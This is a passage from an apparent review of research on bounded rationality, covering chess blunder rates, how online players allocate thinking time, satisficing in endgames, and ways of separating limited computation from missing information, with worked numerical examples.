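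Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted blunders, which they defined as moves that a chess program scored at least 1.5 pawns below its own choice. They used six years of games from a tournament in Monaco where leading grandmasters played each other twice, once in a rapid game and once blindfold, without sight of the pieces. Both kinds of game allowed less than 30 seconds a move on average. Chabris and Hearst compared these with games between the same players at about three minutes a move.

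*Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) repeated the rapid and blindfold counts with a stronger program and added six later years of the tournament.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–98, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–98, Jeremic and colleagues | not counted | 7.21 | 9.02 |
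| 2002–07, Jeremic and colleagues | not counted | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst thought that the gap in blunders between classical and rapid games was substantial and that Chase and Simon had underrated search. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In rapid games, players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or fewer than two more in every 1,000 moves. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, having so much less time for it should have hurt their play more.

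Gobet's argument overlooks how little depth extra time adds. A player who examined 30 moves in every position would lose only about half a ply by searching a sixth as many positions (ln 6 / ln 30 ≈ 0.53). A more selective player who examined three moves in each would lose about 1.6 plies. So even someone who relied entirely on calculation might blunder only a little more often. The rapid games also left time to calculate, so the comparison measures the value of the extra two and a half minutes and is weak evidence about the value of calculation as a whole. And a count of blunders misses small errors, which Gobet himself thinks decide more games at the top level.

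Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference in blunders between rapid and blindfold games. Jeremic and colleagues found a difference well beyond chance in the later years. In the earlier years, they found a significant difference when they counted blunders per move, but not when they counted them per game. Gobet points out that blindfold players may choose safer positions, which would hide some of the harm. Grandmasters therefore probably play worse without sight of the board, perhaps because keeping track of the present position interferes with imagining later ones.

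The recognition and search explanations of chess skill overlap. Chase and Simon held that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board, so recognition guides each step of a search. Gobet built a program on this idea. With 150,000 chunks, or stored patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, it took 85% of the moves it considered from these patterns and the rest from rules of thumb. The patterns lengthen a search by suggesting the next move and shorten it by making a position's value obvious. In Gobet's simulations, average search depth still rose with skill.

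*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes mixed results from other experiments. Some found a difference in search between experts and novices, while others found none. Time pressure and counting backwards should disrupt search more than recognition, and both hurt experts' play more than novices'.

### Where players spend their time

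However much search contributes, a player still has to decide which positions are worth searching. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether players make this decision sensibly. They took 12.49 million games from the website Lichess, with 519 million moves and eleven time limits. They used only plies 15 to 75 to avoid memorised openings and unusually long endings.

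For each position they asked Stockfish for two moves. The first was its choice after a one-ply search, which stands in for what a player would do without thinking. The second was the best move according to a 15-ply search, which plays above grandmaster level and served as the truth. They then used the deep search to score both:

benefit of computation = (deep score of the deep choice) − (deep score of the shallow choice).

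The scores are chances of winning, which Russek and colleagues estimated from the results of real games. The measure is the value of computation, calculated with hindsight and without subtracting anything for the time spent.

In one position, the shallow search chooses to take a pawn with Black's queen. The deep search finds that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force mate, and that Black should offer an exchange of queens instead. The benefit of searching deeper is therefore high. In another position, both searches choose the same rook capture, so the benefit is zero.

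Under every time limit, players thought longer on positions where the benefit was larger. In a game with one minute per player, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a position with a benefit of 0.4 than on one with no benefit. With ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more. As the benefit grew, thinking time rose steeply at first and then more slowly.

The relation was stronger in higher-rated players, which suggests that using time well is part of chess skill. The difference might also arise because Stockfish's shallow choice resembles a strong player's first thought more than a weak player's. Russek and colleagues therefore replaced that choice with the choice of a network trained to imitate weaker players, and the result held. They call the effect of rating "modest", and the relation is weak at all ratings. Within a single game, the rank correlation between benefit and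 thinking time was at most about 0.2 on average, where 1 would mean that both put the moves in the same order, so most of the variation in thinking time must have other causes.

### Estimating the benefit in advance

Players can't know the benefit of a calculation before they do it, so Russek and colleagues also worked out an *expected* benefit. They took the five moves with the highest shallow-search scores and replaced each score with a bell curve centred on that score, with a spread equal to the difference between the move's shallow and deep scores. The expected benefit is the average gain from learning the true scores before choosing.

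Suppose two moves look worth 0.55 and 0.50, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The second move could easily turn out better, and finding out is worth about 0.035. If the standard deviation were 0.01, finding out would be worth almost nothing.

The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did. Players also thought longer when the expected benefit was high but the true benefit was zero, which they couldn't have known in advance. This happened, for example, when a king move that already looked best turned out to be the only good one.

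The calculation still uses information that the players didn't have. The spread of each bell curve comes from the deep search, so the model assumes that players know how wrong their first impression of each move is likely to be. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people might learn to predict their errors from features of the position.

### The cost of clock time

To find out what time is worth, Russek and colleagues grouped positions by the seconds left on the player's clock and by how good the position was. In each group, they counted how often the player went on to win. Let V(T, U) be that share when T seconds remain and the position has value U. Spending *t* seconds then costs about

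V(T, U) − V(T − *t*, U).

They used only positions where the opponent still had plenty of time, because the two clocks tend to run down together.

For example, if players in equal positions win 50% of games with 100 seconds left and 45% with 60 left, using up 40 seconds on thought lowers the probability of winning by 0.05.

The measured cost was higher when less time remained, and it rose faster than the time spent, which could explain why thinking time levels off as the benefit grows. For four times the benefit, a player should think four times as long if cost is proportional to time, but only twice as long if cost rises with the square of time.

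Russek and colleagues calculated the longest thinking time that each benefit would justify and simulated a player who followed this rule. They guessed how long each calculation would take a person by multiplying Stockfish's search times by 20,000. The simulated thinking times had the same general shape as the real ones, and also rose with the starting time and the seconds added after each move.

Real players were slowest in the middle of the game and faster at both ends, whereas the rule predicts that they should speed up steadily as their clocks run down. The clock also affected them less than the rule predicts. They played at different speeds under different time limits even when the clock reading and the position's value were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each kind of game and reuse it. Players might also save effort by using prepared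 openings, which would explain the fast early moves.

V may overstate how much having less time left lowers a player's chance of winning. Players with 60 seconds left may be facing harder positions than players with 100 left, or may be worse at managing time, and these differences could explain some of the fall in their winning rate.

### What the correlation can show

A positive correlation rules out players ignoring how useful extra time is, but it doesn't show that they spend the right amount. Players who gave critical positions only five extra seconds when a minute was needed would also produce a positive correlation.

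It also doesn't show that players estimate the benefit of thinking. A player might check the first move that comes to mind, play it if nothing seems wrong, and otherwise check the next. This player would stop after one check if the first move is good, but would need at least two if it loses a piece. They would therefore think longer where Stockfish finds a larger benefit, without considering whether more thought is worthwhile.

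Difficulty could produce the same pattern. People take longer to choose when they have more options or when the options are harder to tell apart, a regularity known as Hick's law, and their thinking time levels off in those cases too. Russek and colleagues mention this alternative but reply that it doesn't explain why thinking time depends on the time left on the clock. However, a player who spent a fixed share of the remaining time on every hard move would also show that dependence.

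They claim that players behave roughly as if weighing the benefits of looking ahead against its drawbacks, not that players actually calculate this. They leave open which mental process produces the behaviour, so the player who checks moves one at a time is as much a possible explanation of their result as an objection to it.

### The same position at different speeds

In the twelve million games, positions where thinking has a high benefit also differ in many other ways from positions where it has none. So Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, held the position fixed and let the time limit vary. They picked two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess, one where thinking had no benefit and one where its benefit was about 0.15.

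Players thought longer in both positions when the time limit was longer, but the increase was much steeper in the position where thinking helped. Their moves improved there, though the improvement soon levelled off. Extra time made no difference to move quality in the other position.

Weaker players added the most time and improved the most in the position that rewarded thought. Stronger players already chose well in the fastest games. Both studies measure the benefit of thinking from Stockfish's first choice, but a strong player's own first choice may already be the right move. That player would gain almost nothing by thinking longer, so moving quickly is sensible. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that stronger players respond more to the benefit of thinking.

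With only two positions, other differences between them might explain the results. Players also choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may naturally think longer. A position that so many games reach after at least 15 moves by each side probably follows a popular opening, so some players may have remembered the answer.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

In a game simpler than chess, researchers can estimate from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked, which thinking time doesn't reveal. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and try to line up four. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many to search completely.

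Their model of a player has an evaluation function that counts useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line. It searches the most promising continuation first and drops continuations that look bad. It makes human-like mistakes because it adds random errors to its scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers adjusted the model to predict each person's moves as well as possible, then measured how deeply it searched.

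Kuperwajs and colleagues report in their review that the estimated search depth rose with expertise. Experts also overlooked fewer patterns, so they seem to have improved at both looking ahead and evaluating what they saw. Neither extreme position in the old dispute about chess fits this result.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also varied the time allowed per move. With more time, people planned more deeply but didn't play any better. One possible reason is that they also overlooked more patterns, and this poorer evaluation would have offset the extra depth, as in the artificial games where a deeper search gives errors more chances to mislead. But the depth and the oversights are both estimates from the same model, and a different model might split the effect of the extra time between them differently.

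### Playing the first move that seems to win

Herbert Simon thought that people often consider options one at a time and take the first that seems good enough, which he called *satisficing*. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) tests this in chess endgames with up to six pieces, where tablebases show which moves win, draw or lose. The data cover about 227 million choices by nearly 250,000 experienced Lichess players.

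In their model, a player's estimate of a move is less reliable when the move is more complex. They measured complexity by how many moves it takes to force mate and by how many replies the opponent has. To check that these measures capture difficulty, they asked nearly 4,000 players to judge whether particular moves won, drew or lost. The players made more mistakes on the complex moves.

A player who satisfices and one who compares every option should react to complexity in opposite ways. Suppose a player has three winning moves, each with a true value of 1. Two are simple, and the player always sees their value correctly. The third is complex and is equally likely to look worth 1.6 or 0.4. A satisficing player examines the moves in random order and accepts the first that looks worth more than 0.5.

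| | Chance of choosing the complex move | Chance of choosing each simple move |
|---|---|---|
| All three moves simple, either player | 33% | 33% |
| One move complex, player compares all | 50% | 25% |
| One move complex, player satisfices | 17% | 42% |

The player who compares all three moves picks the complex one whenever it happens to look better than it is. The satisficing player gains nothing from overestimating the complex move, because the simple moves are already good enough, but passes it over when underestimating it.

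The Lichess players behaved like the satisficing player. When a winning move was more complex, they chose it less often and chose the other winning moves more often. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that making the forced mate two steps longer reduced the chance that a player would choose the move by 10% to 24%. The later version tests each player separately. For more than 80% of the players with at least 1,000 choices, it rejects the model in which a player compares all options.

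Players may also prefer short wins because they expect to make mistakes, and a long win leaves more chances to spoil it. A quick mate is then worth more to them even though the tablebase gives both moves the same value, so even a player who carefully compared every move would avoid the long wins. The experiment with 4,000 players shows that complexity makes moves harder to judge, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because players could both misjudge complex wins and sensibly avoid them.

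Satisficing is also compatible with rational use of time. A player who is sure that a move wins should stop calculating, as in Simon's example of a forced mate. So Salant and Spenkuch's evidence that players don't evaluate every move before choosing is consistent with players following the value of computation.

The decision is harder for a player who only thinks a move wins. Whether to check the move depends on how likely the judgement is to be wrong and how much time is left. In the 2022 data, players chose a move that gave up the win about 6% of the time. They won 31% of those games, compared with 74% after choosing a winning move. But half of their moves took a second or less, and half the time they had no more than 22 seconds left. Some of the 6% were probably reasonable risks, and others were careless.

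In these positions, extra time reduced mistakes more for players with chess titles than for players without them. The best time to stop thinking therefore differs between players, even when the board and the clock are the same.

### Value or closeness?

Much of this evidence could arise from a simple rule of thinking longer when the leading moves look close. Players following it would not need to estimate what further thought would achieve. Russek and colleagues cite a smaller study of professional games by Uwe Sunde and others, which found that thinking time was related to the gap between the best and second-best moves.

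The closeness rule and the value of computation often agree, but not when the player is already sure of both values. In the example with moves worth 0.55 and 0.50, the gap was the same whether the estimates were rough or precise, but only the rough ones were worth checking.

The endgame data are evidence against the simplest version of the closeness rule. On average, 15 or 16 of the 21 legal moves in those positions won, so the best moves were exactly tied. A player who thought longest about ties would have been very slow, whereas these players usually moved within a couple of seconds. But they were also short of time, which could explain their speed, and a closeness rule with an exception for moves that obviously win would fit their behaviour.

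The expected benefit fits players' thinking times better, which is more direct evidence that players respond to uncertainty as well as to how close the leading moves are. This evidence isn't decisive, because positions where shallow and deep scores differ also tend to be complicated, and people may slow down in complicated positions whether or not thinking will help. A better test would compare positions that are equally complicated and have equally close leading moves, but differ in how likely analysis is to change the player's choice. If players still spent more time where a change was more likely, neither closeness nor complexity could explain it.

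The evidence so far suggests that players allocate their thinking time somewhat rationally. They think longer in positions where it helps, and stronger players do so a little more. Players could do this without estimating the value of thinking, and their use of time differs from the best policy that Russek and colleagues could calculate. A rule such as checking the obvious move and continuing only if it fails takes almost no effort to apply, and it may be about as good as a person can do in a few seconds.

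## How can limited rationality be told apart from missing information?

A chess player who makes a bad move may have failed to work something out, or may have lacked a fact that no amount of work could supply. The player was short of information if what would have helped, such as a tip about the opponent, would also have helped a player who could compute without limit. If it would have been no use to that unlimited player, as with an extra hour of analysis, the problem was limited rationality.

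An hour of search is worth nothing to an unlimited player, who already knows the exact value of every chess position, but a tip about the opponent can still help. Suppose White can play A or B, which both lead to a draw with best play, but this opponent loses 30% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B, and otherwise draws. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, A is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 to White, and B only 0.525. The rules of chess don't imply either percentage, so even an unlimited player would gain from learning them. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use the term "speculative play" for choosing the move that sets the opponent harder problems.

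The answer changes if the opponent is a deterministic program and White has a copy of its code. A player with unlimited computing power could then run the code in every position and find the program's mistakes by calculation alone.

### Hidden cards

Poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see. A player with unlimited computing power could work out the best way to play every hand and still not know what the opponent is holding.

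Hidden cards also make it harder to search. Schmid notes that until recently, search with evaluation functions worked only in games without hidden information. A chess program can score a position by itself, because the board determines everything that could follow. Suppose instead that a poker pot contains 100 chips and the opponent bets another 100. You have a middling hand, which beats a bluff and loses to a strong hand. Calling the bet costs 100 chips and wins 200 if the opponent is bluffing. If the probability of a bluff is *p*, calling is worth

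200*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 100.

This expected value is −40 chips when *p* is 0.2 and +50 when *p* is 0.5, even though your cards, the pot and the bet are the same. A program can't score the situation until it has a probability for each hand the opponent might hold. Those probabilities depend on how the opponent would have played each hand up to this point.

How often the opponent should bluff depends on what they expect from you. If you always call, they should never bluff, and if you always fold, they should bluff every time. Best play is therefore random on both sides. A third of the opponent's bets are bluffs, and you call half the time, so that a bluff breaks even. In chess, as Schmid points out, there is always a best strategy that doesn't randomise. A poker program has to track the probability of every hand for both players and use those probabilities to evaluate the situation.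 DeepStack, which Schmid helped to develop, combined search with neural networks and became the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

A poker player with unlimited computing power could calculate how often to bluff and call without watching any hands. It would still gain from seeing the opponent's cards, which would show whether a given bet was a bluff.

A player can sometimes calculate a hidden card from what they already know. Suppose a poker website shuffles the deck with a program that starts from one of 4.3 billion seed numbers, and a player knows the program but not the seed. Once four shared cards are on the table, the player has seen six cards. Six cards can be dealt in 14.7 billion different sequences, far more than the number of seeds, so usually only one seed fits what the player has seen. A player with unlimited computing power could find that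 seed and work out the opponent's hand. If someone had shuffled the deck by hand, even that player could not work out the opponent's hand this way.

### Waiting for the reply

Chess players often put off planning their next move until the opponent has replied. If Black has 30 possible replies and White needs a minute to prepare for each, preparing for all of them takes half an hour, while waiting means White only has to spend a minute on the reply Black chooses. A player with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by waiting, because it could work out an answer to every reply before the game began.

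Even a White player with unlimited computation would do worse if it had to choose its next two moves together, before Black replied to the first, because the best second move depends on that reply. Waiting therefore gives any player information it needs. It also reduces the calculation required, which helps only a bounded player.

A bounded player can also learn about the position from the opponent's reply. When a strong opponent leaves a knight where White can take it, White has reason to look for a trap. A player with unlimited computation would already know whether there was a trap, so it could learn only about the opponent from the move.

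### A card and a calculation

In an invented example, an agent short of both computing power and information chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if a hidden card is red and a mathematical statement is true, and nothing otherwise. The card is red with probability 0.8. The statement is true, but the agent hasn't done the calculation and gives it a probability of 0.6, independently of the card.

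The agent thinks the gamble is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it takes the safe option. The table shows what it would get on average with more help.

| The agent has | What it does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Takes the safe option | 0.5 |
| Unlimited computing | Gambles | 0.8 |
| A look at the card | Gambles if the card is red | 0.9 |
| Both | Gambles if the card is red | 0.9 |

If the agent gets unlimited computing first and then sees the card, computing seems to be worth 0.3 and the card 0.1. If it sees the card first, the card is worth 0.4 and computing adds nothing. A red card raises the agent's estimate for the gamble to 0.6, which is enough for it to gamble without calculating.

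So the total gain of 0.4 doesn't divide into parts due to computing and information, because either one would correct the same mistake, which is refusing the gamble when the card is red. Averaging over the two orders would credit computing with 0.15 and the card with 0.25, but this split is only a convention. An agent that can have just one of them needs to compare the gain from computing alone, 0.3, with the gain from the card alone, 0.4.

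The unlimited-computing test removes the limit on computing first, then measures what the information is still worth. Looking at the card is worth 0.4 to the bounded agent and 0.1 to an agent with unlimited computing, so 0.3 of its value to the bounded agent comes from making the calculation unnecessary.

These figures hold only if the statement is true, which the agent doesn't know. The agent itself expects 0.5 with no help, 0.68 with unlimited computing, 0.58 with a look at the card and 0.74 with both. The order still matters, since computing is worth 0.18 before seeing the card and 0.16 after. The agent also values computing more than the card, whereas an observer who knew the statement was true would advise it to choose the card.

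### Half of a combination

In the card example, one kind of help could replace the other. In other cases, information is useful only because it makes a calculation possible. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the number is worth $1,000,000. They ask how much somebody should pay to learn the first 20 digits of the combination.

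The usual way to value information puts the value of the digits at zero, because they don't change the probability of any secret number. But they reduce the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. A person with time to try about a million combinations is certain to open the safe if they have the digits, but otherwise has roughly a one-in-a-million chance, worth about 95 cents.

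Halpern and Pass capture this by having the agent choose an algorithm instead of an action. The agent's utility depends on the result and on what the algorithm costs to run. They define

value of computational information = (expected utility of the best algorithm, chosen after learning the information) − (expected utility of the best algorithm, chosen without it).

Computational information is something an agent learns that makes its calculations require less effort or become more reliable. Its value differs from the value of computation, which is the gain from doing a calculation. An agent may not know how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer will be right, so Halpern and Pass, like Hacking, allow states that contradict mathematics, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

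Trying a combination on a real safe is a physical act, so an agent with unlimited computing power but only a few minutes at the safe would still want the digits. An encrypted file is a better example because the agent can test every key on its own computer, so half of the key would be worth nothing to an agent with unlimited computing power.

Halpern and Pass also consider someone who must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If the number is equally likely to be prime or not and the person can't tell, passing is best, so learning a fast and reliable algorithm is worth $999. But if the number is chosen at random from the numbers below 2^40, of which about 3.7% are prime, always answering "not prime" wins about $925 on average, so the same algorithm is worth only about $75.

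Limited computing power can also make information worth less. In another of their examples, a person earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1 on average. An informant multiplies two large primes, sends the person the product, and reveals the number only if the person names the primes. The conversation is worth 99 to somebody who can factor the product and almost nothing to anybody else.

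Halpern and Pass connect this to zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They consider an agent who already knows the claim is true and how every algorithm behaves. For this agent, taking part in the proof is worth no more than a certain increase in computing speed, because a faster computer could have produced anything useful in the messages.

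A practical version of the unlimited-computing test is to ask how much faster the agent's computer would have to be before the information became worthless. For half of the file's key, it would have to be about a million times faster.

### Unfinished reasoning as missing information

Halpern and Pass use the same mathematics for learning a fact and for learning the result of a calculation. The economist Barton Lipman defended a similar approach in 1991. As Howard (2023) summarises in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Lipman noted that it seems inconsistent to assume people can't choose the best action but can choose the best way of deciding. He argued that one can instead describe them as using the best procedure, given different prior beliefs.

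On this approach, a chess player who hasn't analysed a sacrifice is like a card player who hasn't seen a card, and analysing the sacrifice is like turning the card over. *Information and search in computer chess* (Godescu, 2018) similarly describes chess search as a way to reduce uncertainty about a position's value.

The approach is convenient because one theory covers both cases. But the agent's probabilities no longer show whether it lacks a fact or hasn't finished thinking, since either could lead to a probability of 0.6. To tell the difference, somebody has to check whether the answer follows from what the agent already has, such as the rules and the position on the board.

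### Usable information

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If 40% of the sacrifices in a large collection of chess positions win by force, there are 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen one does. Since the position determines the result, anyone who sees the position receives all 0.97 bits in Shannon's sense, even a beginner who can't work out whether the sacrifice wins.

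Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition to take account of what the observer can do. Let *X* be what the observer sees, *Y* what it wants to predict, and V the set of prediction rules it is able to use. Each rule gives a probability to every possible value of *Y*, and the rule's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Then

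usable information from *X* about *Y* = (lowest average penalty for rules in V that ignore *X*) − (lowest average penalty for rules in V that may use *X*).

The main example is an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's sense, it contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

The same happens with the sacrifices. Suppose the beginner's rules can't separate winning positions from losing ones, so the beginner gets no usable information from the board. A stronger player then adds a written verdict, "it wins" or "it loses", which is right 80% of the time. This gives the beginner 0.27 bits of usable information.

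A verdict calculated from the position can't contain more Shannon information about the result than the position does, a rule called the data processing inequality. But Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same mathematics differently, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

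The unlimited-computing test fits this framework well. When V includes every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon information, so the verdict adds no information beyond the position itself. Seeing an opponent's poker hand would still add information, however many rules the observer could use.

The average gain is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore what it sees. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for individual cases, where the gain can be negative. For example, if a sacrifice loses but the verdict is "it wins", the beginner's probability for the true result drops from 0.6 to 0.27, a loss of 1.14 bits.

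### Epiplexity

The source of the information in AlphaZero's network is a puzzle for Shannon's theory. The rules of chess and the learning program are both short, and AlphaZero used no human games, yet training produced a network that takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can produce information for observers with limited time. To measure this information, they look for the shortest way to describe a dataset using a program that runs within a time limit. The description consists of the program and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The number of extra bits is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much looks random to that observer.

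A string of alternating zeros and ones has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. The output of a secure random-number program has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program and a short seed produced it.

Finzi and colleagues compared three simple rules for updating a row of 64 cells, each of which is on or off. They applied each rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. The networks soon learned to predict the row perfectly under one rule and learned nothing under another. Under the third, they kept improving as training continued, and the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short, and an observer with unlimited computation would predict the final row by applying them.

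They also ran an experiment with chess games from Lichess. Some networks read the moves of each game and then the final position, which can be worked out from the moves by simple bookkeeping. Others read the final position first and then predicted the moves that led to it. The total Shannon information is the same in either order. But with enough computing power for training, the networks that read the position first predicted the data less well and learned more structure from it. With little computing power, the order made no difference.

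An observer with unlimited computing power would find no extra structure in either order, so by the unlimited-computing test the difference comes entirely from limited computation. The same is true of the contents of AlphaZero's network, because such an observer could reproduce them from the rules, the learning program and its random seeds.

Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity doesn't measure how useful the structure is for a particular task. A network might learn a great deal about how games reach their final positions without getting any better at choosing a move.

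### What choices alone reveal

All these definitions assume that somebody knows what the agent saw and what it could calculate, but economists often know only what people chose. In Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of rational inattention, people decide how much information to take in by weighing its benefits against the effort of attending to it. The effort of attention and the effort of calculation can lead to the same choices.

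Halpern and Pass discuss a finding that when new health plans became available at Harvard, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. The older professors may have decided that comparing the plans wasn't worth the effort. But they would have made the same choices if they hadn't read the announcement.

Suppose a researcher watches a woman decide many times whether to play a sacrifice. She plays it 80% of the time when it wins and 20% of the time when it loses. These rates could mean that she sees the board unclearly but analyses what she sees perfectly, or that she sees it clearly but makes mistakes in her analysis. Raising the reward for a correct choice may not distinguish the two explanations, because she might choose better by looking more carefully or by calculating for longer.

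Experiments can still show what kind of cost people face. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) found that people in the lab changed their attention in response to rewards, as rational inattention theory predicts. But their choices didn't fit the common assumption that the cost of attention depends on how much it reduces Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The choices fitted better with a model in which some situations are harder to tell apart than others. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) offer a test of whether people have a fixed capacity for learning. If they do, rewards would change what they attend to but not how much. Both studies concern the cost of becoming better informed, which could be a cost of looking or of thinking.

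Some mistakes also fall between missing information and limited calculation. A player who overlooks a bishop in the far corner could have seen it, but calculating more won't help if the player leaves the bishop out. An experimenter could highlight the bishop for some players and give others more time. If highlighting helped much more than time did, the main problem would be attention.

An experimenter who controls both information and calculation can test all four combinations in the card example. One group would get no help, one would see the card, one would receive the result of the calculation, and one would get both. The four groups' averages would show how much the two kinds of help overlap, which comparing any two groups alone cannot do.

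### Endgames with known answers

Chess endgames with few pieces come close to an experiment that holds information fixed. Both players see the whole board, and tablebases give the correct result. Anderson and colleagues used positions with up to six pieces and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions, where no blunder is possible. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

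They wanted to know whether skill, time or the difficulty of the position best predicted blunders. Their simplest measure of difficulty was the *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that were blunders. A player choosing at random would blunder that often. Real players did much better. Amateurs behaved roughly as if they were 15 times as likely to pick a given sound move as a given blunder, and tournament players as if they were 100 times as likely. On this model, when half the moves are blunders, amateurs blunder about 6% of the time and tournament players 1%. When 90% of the moves are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

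To compare the three factors, Anderson and colleagues had a program predict which decisions in a set made by amateurs were blunders. Exactly half were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

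A rise of 0.2 in blunder potential affected the chance of a blunder more than a difference of 600 rating points. Skill still matters, and a player rated 600 points higher will win almost every game, because small differences in the chance of a blunder add up over many moves. Blunder potential also has a built-in advantage in this comparison, since even a player moving at random would blunder more often when more of the available moves are blunders.

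The most useful way to separate computation from information is to compare players who faced exactly the same position. Some endgames came up thousands of times, and in each of 25 of them, players blundered more than 500 times. Within these positions, predictions of whether a player would blunder were correct 62% of the time using ratings alone, 54% using time alone, and 63% using both. Everyone who faced a given position had the same information about the board, so differences in that information can't explain why only some of them blundered.

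In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the blunders weren't deliberate risks. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule that usually works but fails in these positions.

Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position with the same time left. The more likely explanation is that players think longer when they don't know what to do, not that thinking makes them play worse. Measuring the benefit of thinking therefore requires cases where players spend more time for reasons unrelated to how hard they find the move.

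### Howard's test

Howard used the time limit as that reason. His data came from games on Lichess in April 2017, with limits from 15 seconds to 15 minutes per player. He compared moves that the same player made under different time limits, at the same stage of the game and in positions that a chess engine scored about equally. Players thought longer when the limit was longer, so any improvement in their moves was probably due to the extra thought.

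Russek and colleagues found that players think longer where it helps more, but Howard asked whether they think for the right length of time. A player should stop when another second of thought would improve the current move only as much as losing that second would harm the rest of the game. Howard measured both effects as changes in the chance of winning and, much as Russek and colleagues did, used game results to estimate how much losing a second lowers that chance.

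He could observe only the average benefit of the extra seconds under a longer limit, not the benefit of the last one. But each additional second usually helps less than the one before, so the last second helps no more than the average. Suppose a player's moves improve by 0.6 percentage points when thinking time rises from one second to two. A third second would then add at most 0.6 points. If losing a second reduces performance by a full point, the player is thinking for too long.

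Howard found this pattern among weaker players in fast games. For the weakest players under the shortest limits, spending time lost them three to six times as much as it gained. When he grouped moves by the time remaining, across all ratings, he also found that players thought for too long when little time was left. He estimates that players, on average, spent about 40% too long on their moves in 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, though the five-minute result could be due to chance given the number of comparisons he made. For the best players, he found no reliable difference between the gain and the loss from spending time under any limit. This is consistent with their using time optimally, but the test might miss small errors.

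In Howard's model, a player spends time thinking to get signals about the value of each move. This is a rational inattention model, even though everything the player wants to know already follows from the board and the rules. His results show whether players spend the right amount of time, but not how they use it. The results would be the same whether players used the extra seconds to calculate or to notice pieces they had overlooked.

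The engine's score may also leave out how hard a position is for a person to play. If extra thought led players to positions that were easier to play but had the same score, Howard would underestimate the benefit of thinking. He argues that this effect would have to be implausibly large to explain his results.

He also studied the warning that Lichess gives when a player's time is running low, a short beep and a change in the clock's colour. After the warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Since weaker players had been thinking for too long, moving faster probably helped them on balance. The clock had been showing the time all along, so the warning added no information.
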